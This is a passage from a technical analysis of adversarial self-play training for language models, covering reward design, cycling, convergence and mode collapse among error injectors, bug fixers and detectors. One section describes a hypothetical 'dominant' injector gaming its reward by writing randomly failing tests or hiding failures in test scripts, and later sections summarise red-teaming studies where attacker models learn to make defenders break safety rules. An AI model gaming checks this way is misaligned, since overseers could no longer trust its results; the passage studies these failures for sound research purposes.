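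Harmless edits are also a safe choice under this reward. Trying to plant a useful bug has a higher expected reward only if the chance of success exceeds the chance of breaking the program plus 0.4 times the chance that the edit is invalid for another reason. For example, an attempt that succeeds 20% of the time and breaks the program 30% of the time earns −0.1 on average, which is worse than changing nothing. In Wei and colleagues' game, a harmless edit earns −1, the lowest possible reward, so it is never the safer choice.

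If an edit passes the target tests, a reward of 0 is fairer to the injector than a negative reward, because the edit may be a stubborn mutant that causes real damage the tests do not cover.

Bugs that the fixer always repairs also earn 0, but they became more common with training. Liang and colleagues found that the fixer repaired 8.7% of a frozen injector's bugs in all four attempts, compared with 24.0% of a trained injector's. The reward for useful bugs may have contributed to this increase, because it also favours bugs that the teacher can repair. The samples were probably very small, because the percentages match 2 of 23 bugs and 6 of 25.

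### What hard limits cost

A minimum bug size gives the injector little incentive to make larger bugs. Suppose a bug must change at least three files, and each changed file independently has a 90% chance of passing the file-reversion check. A bug in three files then passes 73% of the time, while a bug in six files passes only 53% of the time. Unless larger bugs earn a much higher difficulty reward, the injector does best by changing exactly three files. The fixer then gets little practice with bugs of other sizes.

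Hard limits can also exclude important errors. Replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to" in a payment rule could charge customers the wrong amount, but it changes only one character in one file. If bugs had to change at least two files, this one would receive a reward of −1. The defects that Patel and colleagues collected show that reviewers do miss bugs that are quick to fix.

Designers could instead draw the minimum size at random for each bug, sometimes setting it to a single file. That would allow one-character bugs and stop the injector from always using the same size. Designers could also test for shallowness by running a small frozen detector several times on each valid error and rejecting errors that it always catches. This test would accept a well-hidden one-character error and reject an obvious deletion across ten files. It would also accept errors that no detector could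 find, so designers would need another way to exclude those.

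## When do the two models cycle, and when does one side simply win?

The rewards compared so far rank edits against a fixed opponent, but during training the opponent changes too. Even a reward that ranks edits sensibly at every moment can make the two models cycle through the same strategies, or let one of them win so often that neither learns much.

### A cycle with two kinds of error

Suppose the injector always plants a real error, either an arithmetic slip or a unit error, and the detector has time to check for only one kind. The detector catches the error if it checks for the right kind and misses it otherwise. Let *p* be the probability that the injector plants an arithmetic slip and *q* the probability that the detector checks the arithmetic. An arithmetic slip escapes with probability 1 − *q*, and a unit error with probability *q*.

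The injector gains from planting more arithmetic slips when *q* is below 1/2, and more unit errors when *q* is above 1/2. The detector gains from checking the arithmetic more often when *p* is above 1/2, and less often when *p* is below 1/2. The pair *p* = *q* = 1/2 is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither model can improve by changing only its own strategy. Half of the errors then escape.

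Away from the equilibrium, the models chase each other from one kind of error to the other and back.

Changing the rewards for real errors does not remove this loop. Suppose a missed error earns 1 and a caught one earns *m*. The injector's incentive to switch is multiplied by 1 − *m*, which makes it smaller but does not change its direction. Weighting by severity only moves the balance point, and the models can still cycle around it. For example, if an escaped unit error earns twice as much as an escaped slip, the injector is indifferent when 2*q* = 1 − *q*, so the detector has to check units two thirds of the time.

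### Why gradient steps spiral outwards

Write *x* = *p* − 1/2 and *y* = *q* − 1/2. An error then escapes with probability 1/2 − 2*xy*, so the injector tries to make *xy* small and the detector tries to make it large. Gradient training moves each player along the slope of its own objective. With steps of 0.1 on the game *xy*, and both players moving at once,

new *x* = *x* − 0.1*y*, new *y* = *y* + 0.1*x*.

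After one step, the squared distance from the equilibrium is (*x* − 0.1*y*)² + (*y* + 0.1*x*)² = 1.01(*x*² + *y*²), because the mixed terms cancel. After 100 steps, the distance has grown by about 64% (1.01⁵⁰ ≈ 1.64). The players complete a turn roughly every 63 steps. In the two-error game, the spiral stops only when the probabilities hit 0 or 1, and the models then swing between nearly pure strategies.

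Smaller steps slow the outward drift, but the players still circle. Alternating updates helps more. If the detector responds to the injector's new position instead of its old one, their distance from the center varies by only about 5% over a cycle, so the players neither spiral out nor settle. Juneja and colleagues alternate this way, with five steps for each player. In the game *xy*, five steps against a frozen opponent equal one step five times as long, so the circling would continue.

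### Three ways to damp the cycle

The first remedy, regularisation, charges each player for straying from a reference strategy. In the game *xy*, designers could subtract 0.05*x*² from the injector's objective and 0.05*y*² from the detector's, which pulls both towards the equilibrium. The second, optimistic gradient steps, changes the update rule. Let *z* stand for both players' strategies and *F*(*z*) for the slopes, with signs chosen so that stepping against *F* improves each player's own objective. The rule used by Juneja and colleagues is

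*z*ₜ₊₁ = *z*ₜ − *η*(2*F*(*z*ₜ) − *F*(*z*ₜ₋₁)),

where *η* is the step size. Each player takes the current slope and adds the change since the previous step, in effect assuming that the opponent will keep moving in the same direction.

| Method, with steps of 0.1 | Distance after 100 steps (start = 1) |
|---|---|
| Both players move at once | 1.64 |
| Players take turns | about 1 |
| Both at once, with regularisation | 0.61 |
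| Both at once, with optimistic steps | 0.61 |

Regularisation shrinks the distance to the equilibrium only if its pull exceeds about half the step size. With a tenth of the pull used in the table, the distance still grows by 49%. Language-model training usually pulls towards the initial model, which may not be near the equilibrium. A stronger pull then makes training more stable, but the models settle on a compromise between the equilibrium and their starting behaviour.

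Optimistic steps have two limits in this setting. The slope of *xy* does not change while the opponent is frozen, so the correction can act only on the first of each player's five steps. The formula also amplifies noise, because 2*F*(*z*ₜ) − *F*(*z*ₜ₋₁) has five times the variance of a single gradient if the random errors in two successive gradients are independent, and Juneja and colleagues train on batches of only four examples.

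The third remedy is to train against past opponents. In fictitious play, each player responds to the average of everything its opponent has done. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that these averages approach an equilibrium in any two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves, but the current strategies may keep switching. In the game *xy*, a detector that takes gradient steps against a mix of current and past injectors in effect reacts late, and the delay pushes the players away from the equilibrium.

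Training against past opponents helps more when the detector can learn both checks but forgets the one it has stopped using. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) describes a game in which a critic compares a model's answers with an expert's. Half of the critic's examples come from a store of all the model's past answers, and half from the current batch. Suppose a detector trains on the same mix after the injector has switched entirely to unit errors. If half of the stored errors are arithmetic slips, slips still make up a quarter of the faulty examples, so a detector that stops checking arithmetic keeps losing reward.

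*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to evolve programs that fight for control of a simulated computer. To prevent cycling, each new program had to beat all its predecessors together. Programs that were each evolved against a single opponent beat only about 28% of 294 human-written programs, while the full method produced increasingly general programs in later rounds. But when all past opponents have equal weight, the newest one matters less each round. In an error-injection game with 20 equally weighted versions of the injector, only 5% of the planted errors would come from the current version.

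### Does the convergence proof hold?

Juneja and colleagues go further and offer a proof that their training converges. They regularise each player's objective with a penalty for moving away from the initial model's output probabilities and an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability over many outputs. These terms make each objective strongly concave in the player's own strategy, so against any fixed opponent it curves downwards and has a single peak. They infer that the game is strongly monotone, a condition under which optimistic steps approach a unique equilibrium at a steady rate.

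That inference fails for general-sum games, and theirs is one. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) notes that every monotone game is concave but that the converse does not hold. A small example shows why. Let the two players' payoffs be

−*x*²/2 + *cxy* and −*y*²/2 + *cxy*.

Each payoff is strongly concave in the player's own variable whatever the value of *c*. Strong monotonicity also requires that, for some positive *μ* and any two points *z* and *z*′,

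(*F*(*z*) − *F*(*z*′)) · (*z* − *z*′) ≥ *μ*|*z* − *z*′|².

Here *F* = (*x* − *cy*, *y* − *cx*). Comparing the points (1, 1) and (0, 0) gives 2(1 − *c*) on the left, which is negative when *c* exceeds 1. *F* then also fails the eigenvalue test in *Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints* (2017), which requires both eigenvalues of its matrix of derivatives, 1 − *c* and 1 + *c*, to be positive.

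An increase by either player gives the other an incentive to increase further. With *c* = 2 and ordinary steps of 0.1, two players who start at the same nonzero value move 10% further from zero with each step. If both must stay between −1 and 1, the game has three equilibria, at (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the promised unique equilibrium does not exist either.

The argument works in a zero-sum interaction. Changing the first payoff to −*x*²/2 − *cxy* makes the cross terms cancel, so the left side is *x*² + *y*² for every *c*. *Bandit learning in concave N-person games* (2018) accordingly classifies all strictly convex-concave zero-sum games as monotone.

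The game of Juneja and colleagues is closer to this case than you would expect from its general-sum label. For a real error, twice the injector's reward plus the detector's reward is always 1, whether or not the detector catches it. Doubling a player's reward does not change its preferences, so the players' interests are exactly opposed on real errors. They are not exactly opposed on harmless edits, because the detector's reward still depends on its verdict while the injector's does not. The regularisation they use is too weak to compensate. In a small version with one harmless edit and one real error, and all probabilities at one half, coefficients of 0.01 give each player a curvature of 0.08, but the condition requires more than 1.

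Another possible repair to the proof uses the fact that a harmless edit always gives the injector less reward than any real error. An injector free to choose any text would therefore almost stop producing harmless edits, and the remaining game is zero-sum up to scale. But a real injector cannot always distinguish harmless edits from real errors. The argument also concerns probabilities, but training changes network weights, and the objectives are not concave in those weights. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge this gap and do not claim to find the equilibrium.

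### What the stabilisers add in practice

The case for entropy regularisation and optimistic steps therefore rests more on experiment. Juneja and colleagues trained detectors with and without them, then measured how often GPT-OSS-20B solved problems when each detector checked its steps. All figures are percentages.

| Training | MATH500 | JEEBench | OlympiadBench | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
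| Full method | 91.0 | 73.0 | 90.0 | 85.2 |
| No entropy regularisation | 86.4 | 69.4 | 85.5 | 80.9 |
| No optimistic steps | 84.6 | 67.9 | 83.7 | 79.2 |
| Neither | 83.6 | 67.2 | 82.8 | 78.4 |

The two components overlap, since removing both lowers performance by 6.8 points, while removing them one at a time lowers it by 4.3 and 6.0, which add up to 10.3. Whether the game beats training a detector without an injector also seems to depend on them. A detector trained without an injector, on step labels from a tree search, scored 91.0, 68.3 and 84.7 on the same three benchmarks, and the game with neither component scored lower on all three.

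The table measures accuracy, which doesn't show whether the models cycle. Entropy regularisation could raise accuracy by keeping the planted errors varied, and optimistic steps could raise it simply because they suit the learning rate. Testing the detector at several points during training, each time on errors from every earlier injector, would show whether it loses and then regains the ability to find them.

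### Have language models been seen to cycle?

Clear reports of cycling among planted errors are hard to find. The closest observation comes from a game in which one model, the challenger, writes mathematics questions and another, the solver, answers them. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) studied an existing method for this game called R-Zero. Its challenger earns the most reward when the solver's most common answer appears in half of its attempts, and loses reward for questions that resemble others in the same batch. This repetition penalty fell during training, yet new questions increasingly resembled those from earlier rounds. The penalty covers only the current batch, so the challenger loses no reward for returning to an old kind of question.

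They call this "cross-iteration mode cycling", but the measurement doesn't distinguish cycling from collapse. Similarity to earlier questions would also rise if the challenger settled permanently on a few kinds of question.

Their remedy stores past questions and penalises new ones for resembling either the closest stored question or the store as a whole. About 30% of the solver's training data comes from the store. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the average score on seven mathematics benchmarks reached 50.7% after three rounds and 52.6% after five. R-Zero reached 49.1% and usually levelled off or declined after three rounds. The new method also measures similarity differently from R-Zero, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to the store alone.

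When an old error works again in an error-injection game, the detector has forgotten how to catch it. The part of this remedy that adds stored errors to the detector's training would address that weakness, but the part that penalises the injector for returning to old errors would hide it.

In some adversarial games, the models keep changing without an obvious cycle. In *GPT-Red* (2026), an attacker model tests a defender's resistance to malicious instructions. The attacker switches to other attacks each time the defender fixes a weakness, and later attackers do better against earlier defenders.

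Forgetting, one ingredient of cycling, does occur in a repair game. Liang and colleagues tested their fixer on 721 real software tasks before and after one round of training. After training, it solved 65 tasks that it had previously failed and failed 44 that it had previously solved. Some of these changes are luck, because a model can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. But the fixer could have suffered a considerable loss of older skills despite its net gain of 21 tasks.

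### When every attempt ends the same way

Saturation can happen without the two models chasing each other. If a detector catches an error with probability *d* on each reading, all eight readings in a group catch it with probability *d*⁸, which is 0.66 at *d* = 0.95 and 0.92 at *d* = 0.99. When all eight catch it, the detector learns nothing from that group. The same calculation applies to the injector when it tries eight real errors and the detector catches each with probability *d*.

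A group needs 14 readings at *d* = 0.95, and 69 at *d* = 0.99, before its chance of being silent falls below one half. Even a group that is not silent may provide little useful signal. If one of eight readings misses the error, that reading gets an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others gets +0.38, so much of the update depends on a single sample. Li et al.'s GASP paper shows that updates become noisy in this way when one outcome is rare.

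In Juneja and colleagues' game, the injector gets a separate reward for errors that are caught. This keeps a losing injector learning to plant real errors, but gives it no signal about how to hide them.

### Rewarding bugs that a teacher can repair

In the repair game of Liang and colleagues, by contrast, most of the 63 groups gave no training signal because every repair attempt failed. The 13 useful groups came from only a few source issues.

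Liang and colleagues gave a frozen teacher model the 47 bugs that the fixer never repaired, to find out whether they could be repaired at all. The teacher repaired 17 of them at least once in four attempts, and 9 at least twice. The researchers then briefly trained the fixer to imitate successful repairs by the teacher. When they retested the fixer on five of the bugs it had never repaired, it repaired three of them in some attempts but not others.

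Increasing the number of attempts alone would have helped less. In a separate test with fixed models, going from four attempts to eight raised the share of mixed groups only from 49.4% to 55.3%.

The injector's reward follows from this diagnosis. A valid bug earns 1 in either of two cases, and 0 otherwise:

- The fixer fails all four attempts and the teacher succeeds in at least two. The fixer then imitates the teacher's repairs.
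- After that imitation, the fixer succeeds in some attempts but less often than the teacher. The fixer then practises the bug by reinforcement learning.

Like the maze-building reward of Dennis and colleagues, this reward is based on the gap in performance between two solvers, so it is zero for a bug that neither can repair. It is also zero for a bug that the fixer repairs twice and the teacher once, although the fixer could learn from its own mixed results.

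Liang and colleagues compared their method with their own version of Self-play SWE-RL (SSR), which rewards the injector based on the fixer's solve rate. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved after the final round on SWE-bench Pro (real software repairs) and TerminalBench (command-line tasks).

| Training | SWE-bench Pro | TerminalBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 11.0 |
| SSR-style game | 29.1 | 13.1 |
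| SSR-style game with a teacher | 29.9 | 14.7 |
| SWE-growth | 31.7 | 17.2 |

The second comparison is fairer, because both methods use a teacher, start from the same models and have similar computing budgets. But they differ in more than the injector's reward. The SSR-style fixer practised on every bug that produced mixed results, while the SWE-growth fixer practised only on those where the teacher did better. When Liang and colleagues changed only this selection rule, and only for the last round, SWE-growth scored 31.0% instead of 31.7%. Selection therefore explains some of the 1.8-point gap, but how much the injector's reward contributes is unknown.

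The reward seems to change the bugs in the intended direction. The teacher repaired 60.0% of the trained injector's bugs in all four attempts, compared with 39.1% of a frozen injector's. Among bugs with mixed results for the fixer, the teacher did better on 9 of 9 from the trained injector and 6 of 10 from the frozen one. These are very small samples.

The amount of training was also small. In the first full round, the fixer received five imitation updates and nine reinforcement updates at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸. Its SWE-bench Pro score rose from 28.5% to 30.2%, a large gain for so little training. The reported spread of about one point comes from repeated evaluations of the same trained model, so it does not measure how much results vary between training runs.

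### Choosing a weaker opponent

Another way to avoid one-sided rounds is to change which versions of the two models are paired. After one round of training, the injector of Chen and colleagues fooled the detector, which had also been trained for one round, with only 13.2% of its valid errors. Adding data from this pairing to the first round's data lowered the detector's accuracy on ProcessBench, a set of human-labelled solution steps, from 76.8% to 72.0%. They then paired the new injector with the original detector, which it fooled 32.5% of the time. Training the original detector on the data from both rounds gave an accuracy of 77.7%.

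Silent groups explain part of the difference. Chen and colleagues collect four verdicts on each error and prefer errors that receive both right and wrong verdicts. If every error were equally hard, about 43% would receive both at a miss rate of 13.2%, and about 78% would at a miss rate of 32.5%.

But a lack of signal should leave a detector unchanged, so it doesn't explain why this one got worse. Chen and colleagues suggest overfitting, and wrong labels may also have contributed. Suppose 5% of the edits that pass the validity check are harmless and the detector never flags them. They would make up 38% of the errors counted as missed in the one-sided match, but only 15% in the balanced one. Training on these edits as if they were errors would teach the detector to flag correct steps.

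Training against an older detector rewards the injector for errors that the newest detector may already catch, so a balanced win rate does not show that the errors are hard for the newest detector. Keeping several older detectors, and using the newest of them that still loses a reasonable share of rounds, would limit this problem.

### Making rare successes more common

In GASP, a solver has to continue a damaged solution. GASP deals with saturation by teaching the losing side directly. If the solver recovers with probability *p*, a group of *G* attempts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*G*. At *p* = 0.01, 8% of groups of eight contain a success.

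Li and colleagues therefore add repair guidance. They give the model both the original passage and the damaged one, and it writes a short correction. Training then makes the model more likely to produce that correction from the damaged passage alone. The model can write the correction without outside help because comparing the two passages makes the error easy to find.

Li and colleagues also tried corrections written by GPT-5. Across the four models, recovery reached 53% to 67% with these corrections, which was higher than with the game alone but well below the 96% to 99% with the model's own corrections. They attribute the gap to the models assigning GPT-5's wording a lower probability than their own. Under some simplifying assumptions, a small training step on a correction helps in proportion to how likely the model already was to write it.

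A maze experiment shows the same mechanism on a smaller scale. An agent first learned a route to a goal and then had to reach the goal from a misleading starting point. With reinforcement learning alone, it wandered for a long time and partly forgot the original route. When it also imitated its own successful returns to that route, it learned faster and kept what it knew.

Scarcity may be only part of the explanation in the language-model experiment. The untrained models recovered in 12% to 15% of the test cases. If all cases were equally hard, a group of eight attempts would contain at least one success 65% to 72% of the time. The true share is lower because some cases are much harder than others. Even so, the guidance probably also helps by showing the model what a correction looks like.

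A detector could learn in the same way. It would compare the original step with the edited one, explain the error, and then practise giving that explanation when shown only the edited step. This suits error injection because the correct version always exists. But if the work contains no evidence of the error, the detector would learn to invent a reason for flagging it. This could happen with a changed number of retries, for example, if the correct number appears only in a contract.

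### A detector that flags everything

A detector trained only on faulty work can win every round by flagging everything. The injector then earns the same reward for every real error, and the game saturates even though the detector has learned nothing about errors.

Clean examples remove this shortcut if there are enough of them. Let *c* be the share of clean steps, and let a right verdict earn 1 and a wrong one −1. Flagging everything earns 1 − 2*c* on average. A detector that flags real errors with probability *d* and correct steps with probability *f* does better than that when

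*c*/(1 − *c*) > (1 − *d*)/(1 − *f*).

For a weak detector with *d* = 0.2 and *f* = 0.05, the clean share has to exceed about 46%. When the clean share is one half, the left side is 1, so any detector that flags real errors more often than correct steps beats one that flags everything. It also beats one that flags nothing. Juneja and colleagues' half-and-half mix is therefore a sensible default.

Mixing in correct steps doesn't keep the detector's tendency to flag steady, though. Chen and colleagues do this too, and they report their detector's accuracy on faulty and correct steps in PRM800K, another human-labelled set. After the first round, accuracy rose from 74.2% to 86.1% on faulty steps but fell from 67.8% to 59.4% on correct ones. After the second round, the figures were 76.9% and 74.8%. On a third benchmark, the first round instead made the detector flag less. Average accuracy rose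 in both rounds on both benchmarks, so it doesn't reveal these swings.

The clean examples also have to resemble the injector's work, or the detector can learn to flag the injector's style. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) handles a similar problem in safety training, where a defender could win by refusing every request. Its attacker rewrites harmless requests as well as harmful ones, so some suspicious-looking requests are harmless. An injector could likewise reword some correct steps while keeping them correct. Those rewrites need a validity check too, because an accidental error would teach the detector to accept faulty work.

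## Why do injectors settle on a few kinds of error?

Nearly all the injector rewards described so far score one planted error at a time, so repeating a successful error earns as much as finding a new one until the detector learns to catch it. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves a general version of this for models trained on right and wrong answers. Without regularisation, every mix of fully rewarded outputs is equally good, whether an even spread or a single output repeated.

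### How the more common trick wins

This indifference does harm because training changes the mix of errors the injector started with. Suppose an injector uses trick A in 30% of its attempts and trick B in 10%. Both always succeed, and the other 60% of attempts fail. In a simple model of training, each option has one adjustable number, and a higher number makes the option more likely. Each update changes that number by the option's frequency times its advantage. The average reward is 0.4, so both tricks have an advantage of 0.6, but A's number rises by 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 while B's rises by only 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06.

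If small updates of this kind continue until only 1% of attempts fail, A makes up about 95% of attempts and B about 4%. A starts out three times as common as B and ends up 24 times as common, although it never works better than B. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise attributes the pressure to the goal of maximising average reward, not to a fault in a particular algorithm.

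### Keeping a bug at the right difficulty

Rewarding moderate difficulty does not stop injectors from settling on a few kinds of error. In SSR, a bug-repair game by Wei and colleagues, the injector gets the most reward when the fixer repairs a bug in roughly a quarter of its attempts. Their theoretical analysis shows that a clever injector could keep the solve rate at that level while the fixer learns nothing useful.

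A "dominant" injector does this with random failures. If it is allowed to edit the tests, it can write one that passes a quarter of the time, whatever the fixer does. If the designers forbid randomness, the test can compute a random-looking number from the text of the submitted code, with an exception that lets the original program pass. If the designers fix the tests, the injector can put the random failure in the program itself and scramble the whole codebase so that the fixer cannot find it. The fixer then does best by changing nothing. SSR's injector also writes the script that runs the tests and the program that reads the results, so it might hide a random failure in either of them.

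In such a game, only luck would separate the fixer's successful attempts from its failed ones, so the fixer would train on noise. This would be easy to miss, because at a solve rate of 0.26, about 91% of groups of eight attempts contain both successes and failures, so few groups are silent.

The strategy works only under strong assumptions. The injector must be free to write almost any code, and its scrambling must defeat the fixer. It must also understand the game it is in. Wei and colleagues suggest that without this understanding, even a superintelligent injector might miss the strategy. They add that the scrambling version is not strictly dominant, because a fixer could lower the solve rate by making the program worse, although it has no incentive to. Training is also unlikely to build up the strategy in stages, because a random failure in readable code is easy to find and delete, so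 the injector would earn little reward until its scrambling worked.

A "tunnel-vision" injector needs much less. It picks one kind of problem and adjusts a single difficulty setting. Wei and colleagues give the example of long multiplication, where an injector can keep adding digits as the solver improves. It can also chain several moderately hard problems and require the solver to get them all right. If the solver gets each link right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it solves a chain of six 26% of the time. To keep the solve rate near that level, the injector needs 13 links when the solver improves to 90% per link, and 26 links at 95%.

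This would look like progress in a comparison with frozen opponents, because later chains beat earlier solvers more often, but the errors get harder without getting more varied. A detector game could have the same problem if the injector buried the same sign error in longer and longer algebra. This strategy requires no understanding of the game, so it seems the more realistic danger, although Wei and colleagues do not report seeing it. The one-line bugs their injector planted under plain instructions show narrowing, but not the tuning of a single setting.

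Besides keeping the injector close to its instructions, Wei and colleagues recommend starting from large and varied collections of real code. They also advise ending training before the injector fully masters its reward. This is a considerable concession, because in zero-sum games such as Go and chess, programs reach superhuman skill through more self-play. They give no rule for when to stop.

### Does regularisation prevent collapse?

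Juneja and colleagues take a more optimistic view. They argue that, because of the penalty for moving away from the initial model, their injector "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution". Against a fixed detector, the injector's best strategy under this penalty gives an edit *a* the probability

*π**(*a*) = *π*₀(*a*) exp(*V*(*a*)/*τ*) / *Z*.

Here *π*₀(*a*) is the initial model's probability of writing the edit, *V*(*a*) is the edit's average reward, *τ* is the strength of the penalty, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. An exponential is never zero, so every edit the initial model could write keeps a positive probability.

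That is correct, but a positive probability can be too small to matter. If two edits start out equally likely and their average rewards differ by *g*, the better one ends up exp(*g*/*τ*) times as likely as the other. An entropy bonus of strength *c* changes the divisor to *τ* + *c*. Juneja and colleagues set both *τ* and *c* to 0.01, so their divisor is 0.02. For comparison, the table also shows a divisor of 0.05, which concentrates the probability less.

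| Difference in average reward | Odds at 0.05 | Odds at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 490 million to 1 | 5 × 10²¹ to 1 |
| 0.1 | 7.4 to 1 | 148 to 1 |
| 0.02 | 1.5 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 |

In Juneja and colleagues' game, a difference of 0.1 is only the gap between a valid error that escapes 60% of the time and one that escapes 50% of the time. An injector that used the first error 148 times as often as the second would in practice have collapsed. The researchers acknowledge that a small *τ* concentrates the injector on the edits with the highest reward, but they don't connect this with their claim about collapse.

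The formula describes where training would end if the detector were fixed. A detector that keeps learning reduces the differences in reward between kinds of error, which gives the penalty more influence. So regularisation is worst at preserving variety while one kind of error works much better than the rest, and it works best once the detector has learned to catch that kind.

The injector also loses little reward by dropping whole kinds of error. Suppose the initial injector uses five kinds equally often. Dropping four of them increases the penalty by 0.01 × ln 5 = 0.016 and reduces the entropy bonus by the same amount. The injector therefore gains by using only its best kind once that kind escapes detection about three percentage points more often than the average of the five. *ARMOR* (2026) explains that this happens because the usual penalty lowers a model's reward for writing what the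 initial model would rarely have written, but not for leaving out what it would have written.

Changing the penalty may not help. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) argues that reversing the direction of the comparison, or making it symmetric, also fails to prevent collapse when rewards differ. *ARMOR* found that a very strong penalty pulls the model back towards its weaker starting point. With a weak penalty, the network may be unable to represent the ideal mix, which is everything the initial model would write except the failures. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that training then tends towards a few valid outputs.

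The proof is also limited because it treats each string of text as a separate action. An injector can spread its probability over 1,000 wordings of one trick and get an entropy bonus of 0.01 × ln 1,000, or about 0.07. Adding a second trick with another 1,000 wordings raises the bonus by only 0.007. The injector can therefore get most of the bonus by rephrasing one trick.

### Measurements from red-teaming

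Direct measurements of how the variety of planted errors changes during training are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from automated red-teaming, in which an attacker model writes messages meant to make a defender model break its safety rules. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, trained an attacker and a defender together in three runs. The attacker wrote 16 messages for each of 96 harmful requests and received a reward of 1 for each message that a classifier judged successful and 0 for each of the rest. After every two attacker updates, the defender trained on the successful attacks.

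To measure variety, Tava had the attacker write eight messages for each of 26 other requests. An embedding model turned each message into a list of numbers representing its content, and the average distance between the lists for the same request showed how much the messages differed. The table compares the untrained attacker with the attacker after 24 updates. Tava measured success against the original defender, so the defender's training doesn't affect these figures.

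| Measure | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance | 0.221 → 0.143 | 0.228 → 0.137 | 0.235 → 0.143 |
| Success on the first try | 4% → 73% | 0% → 58% | 0% → 81% |
| Near-duplicates | 4.5% → 21.2% | 3.0% → 19.2% | 0% → 13.0% |

In two of the runs, variety rose to 41% and 66% above its starting level before it fell, so a much shorter experiment could have suggested that variety increases. Part of the fall came from messages getting longer, because longer messages tend to lie closer together in this measure. Among messages of similar length, the distance fell by 28% to 33%, compared with 36% to 40% overall. Tava decided when to stop after seeing interim results, which makes the statistical intervals too optimistic, but all three runs ended in nearly the same place.

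### Where the narrowing starts

The defender could cause the narrowing by blocking one attack after another until few still work. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) tested this by freezing the defender in one run and halving the attacker's learning rate in another. The figures give the average distance as a share of its starting value.

| Training | After 12 updates | After 24 updates |
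|---|---|---|
| Both models learn | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Defender frozen | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Attacker learns at half speed | 1.00 | 0.71 |

The attacker settled on a few kinds of error later against a learning defender than against a frozen one, but it still did so. Slower learning delayed this further. Each setup had only one run, and chance differences between runs are large early on. The first two runs in the table had identical settings for their first two updates, yet their scores already differed by 0.16.

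The records suggest that the reward is the cause instead. In all 72 attacker updates of the three earlier runs, the successful messages resembled one another more than the messages in the full set did. The messages most similar to an earlier success were also 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than the others, even when the defender never changed. Training on success alone therefore pushes the attacker towards a narrower range of messages than it currently produces.

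By the end of the run in which both models learned, 83% to 88% of the messages began with the same four words. The attacker had nearly abandoned other openings, although messages with them still succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 62% for the common one. If the opening itself caused that difference, the formula above, with this experiment's penalty strength of 0.005, would give odds of e²⁰, or about 490 million to 1, in its favor. Training would then have stopped well short of the optimum.

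Tava did not test the causal link directly, for example by changing the reward or measuring how each update altered the probability of fixed messages. The advantage of some messages might come from a bias in the classifier, not a weakness in the defender.

### Would planted errors narrow in the same way?

The main conditions are the same in error injection. The injector earns reward for individual successes, training compares attempts within a group, and some tricks work better than others. A validity check could narrow the range of errors further, because the injector benefits from kinds of error that reliably pass.

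A stronger detector might slow the injector's narrowing to a few kinds of error. Tava's defender took only about 12 small optimisation steps at each update, so a detector with more training might learn to catch a common trick before the injector came to rely on it. The work being edited also varies more than the requests in a red-teaming experiment, and an error has to fit the step or program around it, so planted errors look different even when the trick is the same. A fair measurement of variety would therefore compare several errors planted in the same step, much as Tava compared messages written for the same request.

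### Adding randomness to the wording

An obvious remedy for an attacker that becomes too predictable is to reward unpredictability. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried two ways of doing this in AdvGRPO, another red-teaming game. One adds a bonus when the attacker's choice of the next token becomes too certain, but only for the first five tokens, where the attacker usually settles on an approach. The other, OPEFO, rebalances the updates to keep token-level randomness roughly constant. They trained three attackers for 200 steps each and compared eight messages per request.

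| Measure | No remedy | Bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level entropy | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Average distance between messages | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |

The bonus raised token-level entropy by more than half but the distance between messages by only 0.04, and the success rate dropped by about ten points. A somewhat larger bonus made the text incoherent. When Bullwinkel and colleagues read the messages, they found the same narrow set of approaches with new surface details. We would expect this from the calculation with 1,000 wordings, since a model can become less predictable word by word without trying a different idea.

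They conclude that the reward causes the collapse, because it favours whichever approach works reliably and gives no credit for alternatives. They suggest rewarding new strategies, giving the attacker several different instructions, or training it against a range of defenders, but they did not test these ideas. In their main experiments, they used the version of the defender from when the attacker's reward levelled off, because further training risked fitting the defender to a narrow set of attacks. Designers can use this stopping point as a practical way to limit self-play, as Wei and colleagues recommend.

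### Training against several detectors

*GPT-Red* provides some evidence for using many defenders. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often collapsed onto a narrow class of attacks. Adding more defenders, especially ones with different strengths, encouraged it to look for the weaknesses of each. OpenAI's researchers also trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then took the attacks it found against each one and tried them on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, so the attacker had adapted to its opponents.

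The evidence is suggestive but incomplete. When attacks fail to transfer, it shows that they vary from one defender to another, but not that the attacks against any one defender are varied. The researchers judged the final attacker's diversity by reading its output, and they give no figures comparing the variety of attacks with one defender and with many.

The attacker in *GPT-Red* could also query the defender before submitting an attack, which an injector usually cannot do. Suppose an injector is equally likely to face detector A or detector B. A unit error escapes A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, a sign error does the reverse, and a rounding error escapes both 55% of the time. An injector that can identify the detector gets an average reward of 0.8 by using unit errors against A and sign errors against B. Without that information, unit errors and sign errors each average 0.5 and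 rounding errors average 0.55, so the injector does best by planting rounding errors every time. Using several detectors therefore encourages variety only if the injector can tell them apart, for instance from a label or a few trial verdicts.

### Choosing the kind of error in advance

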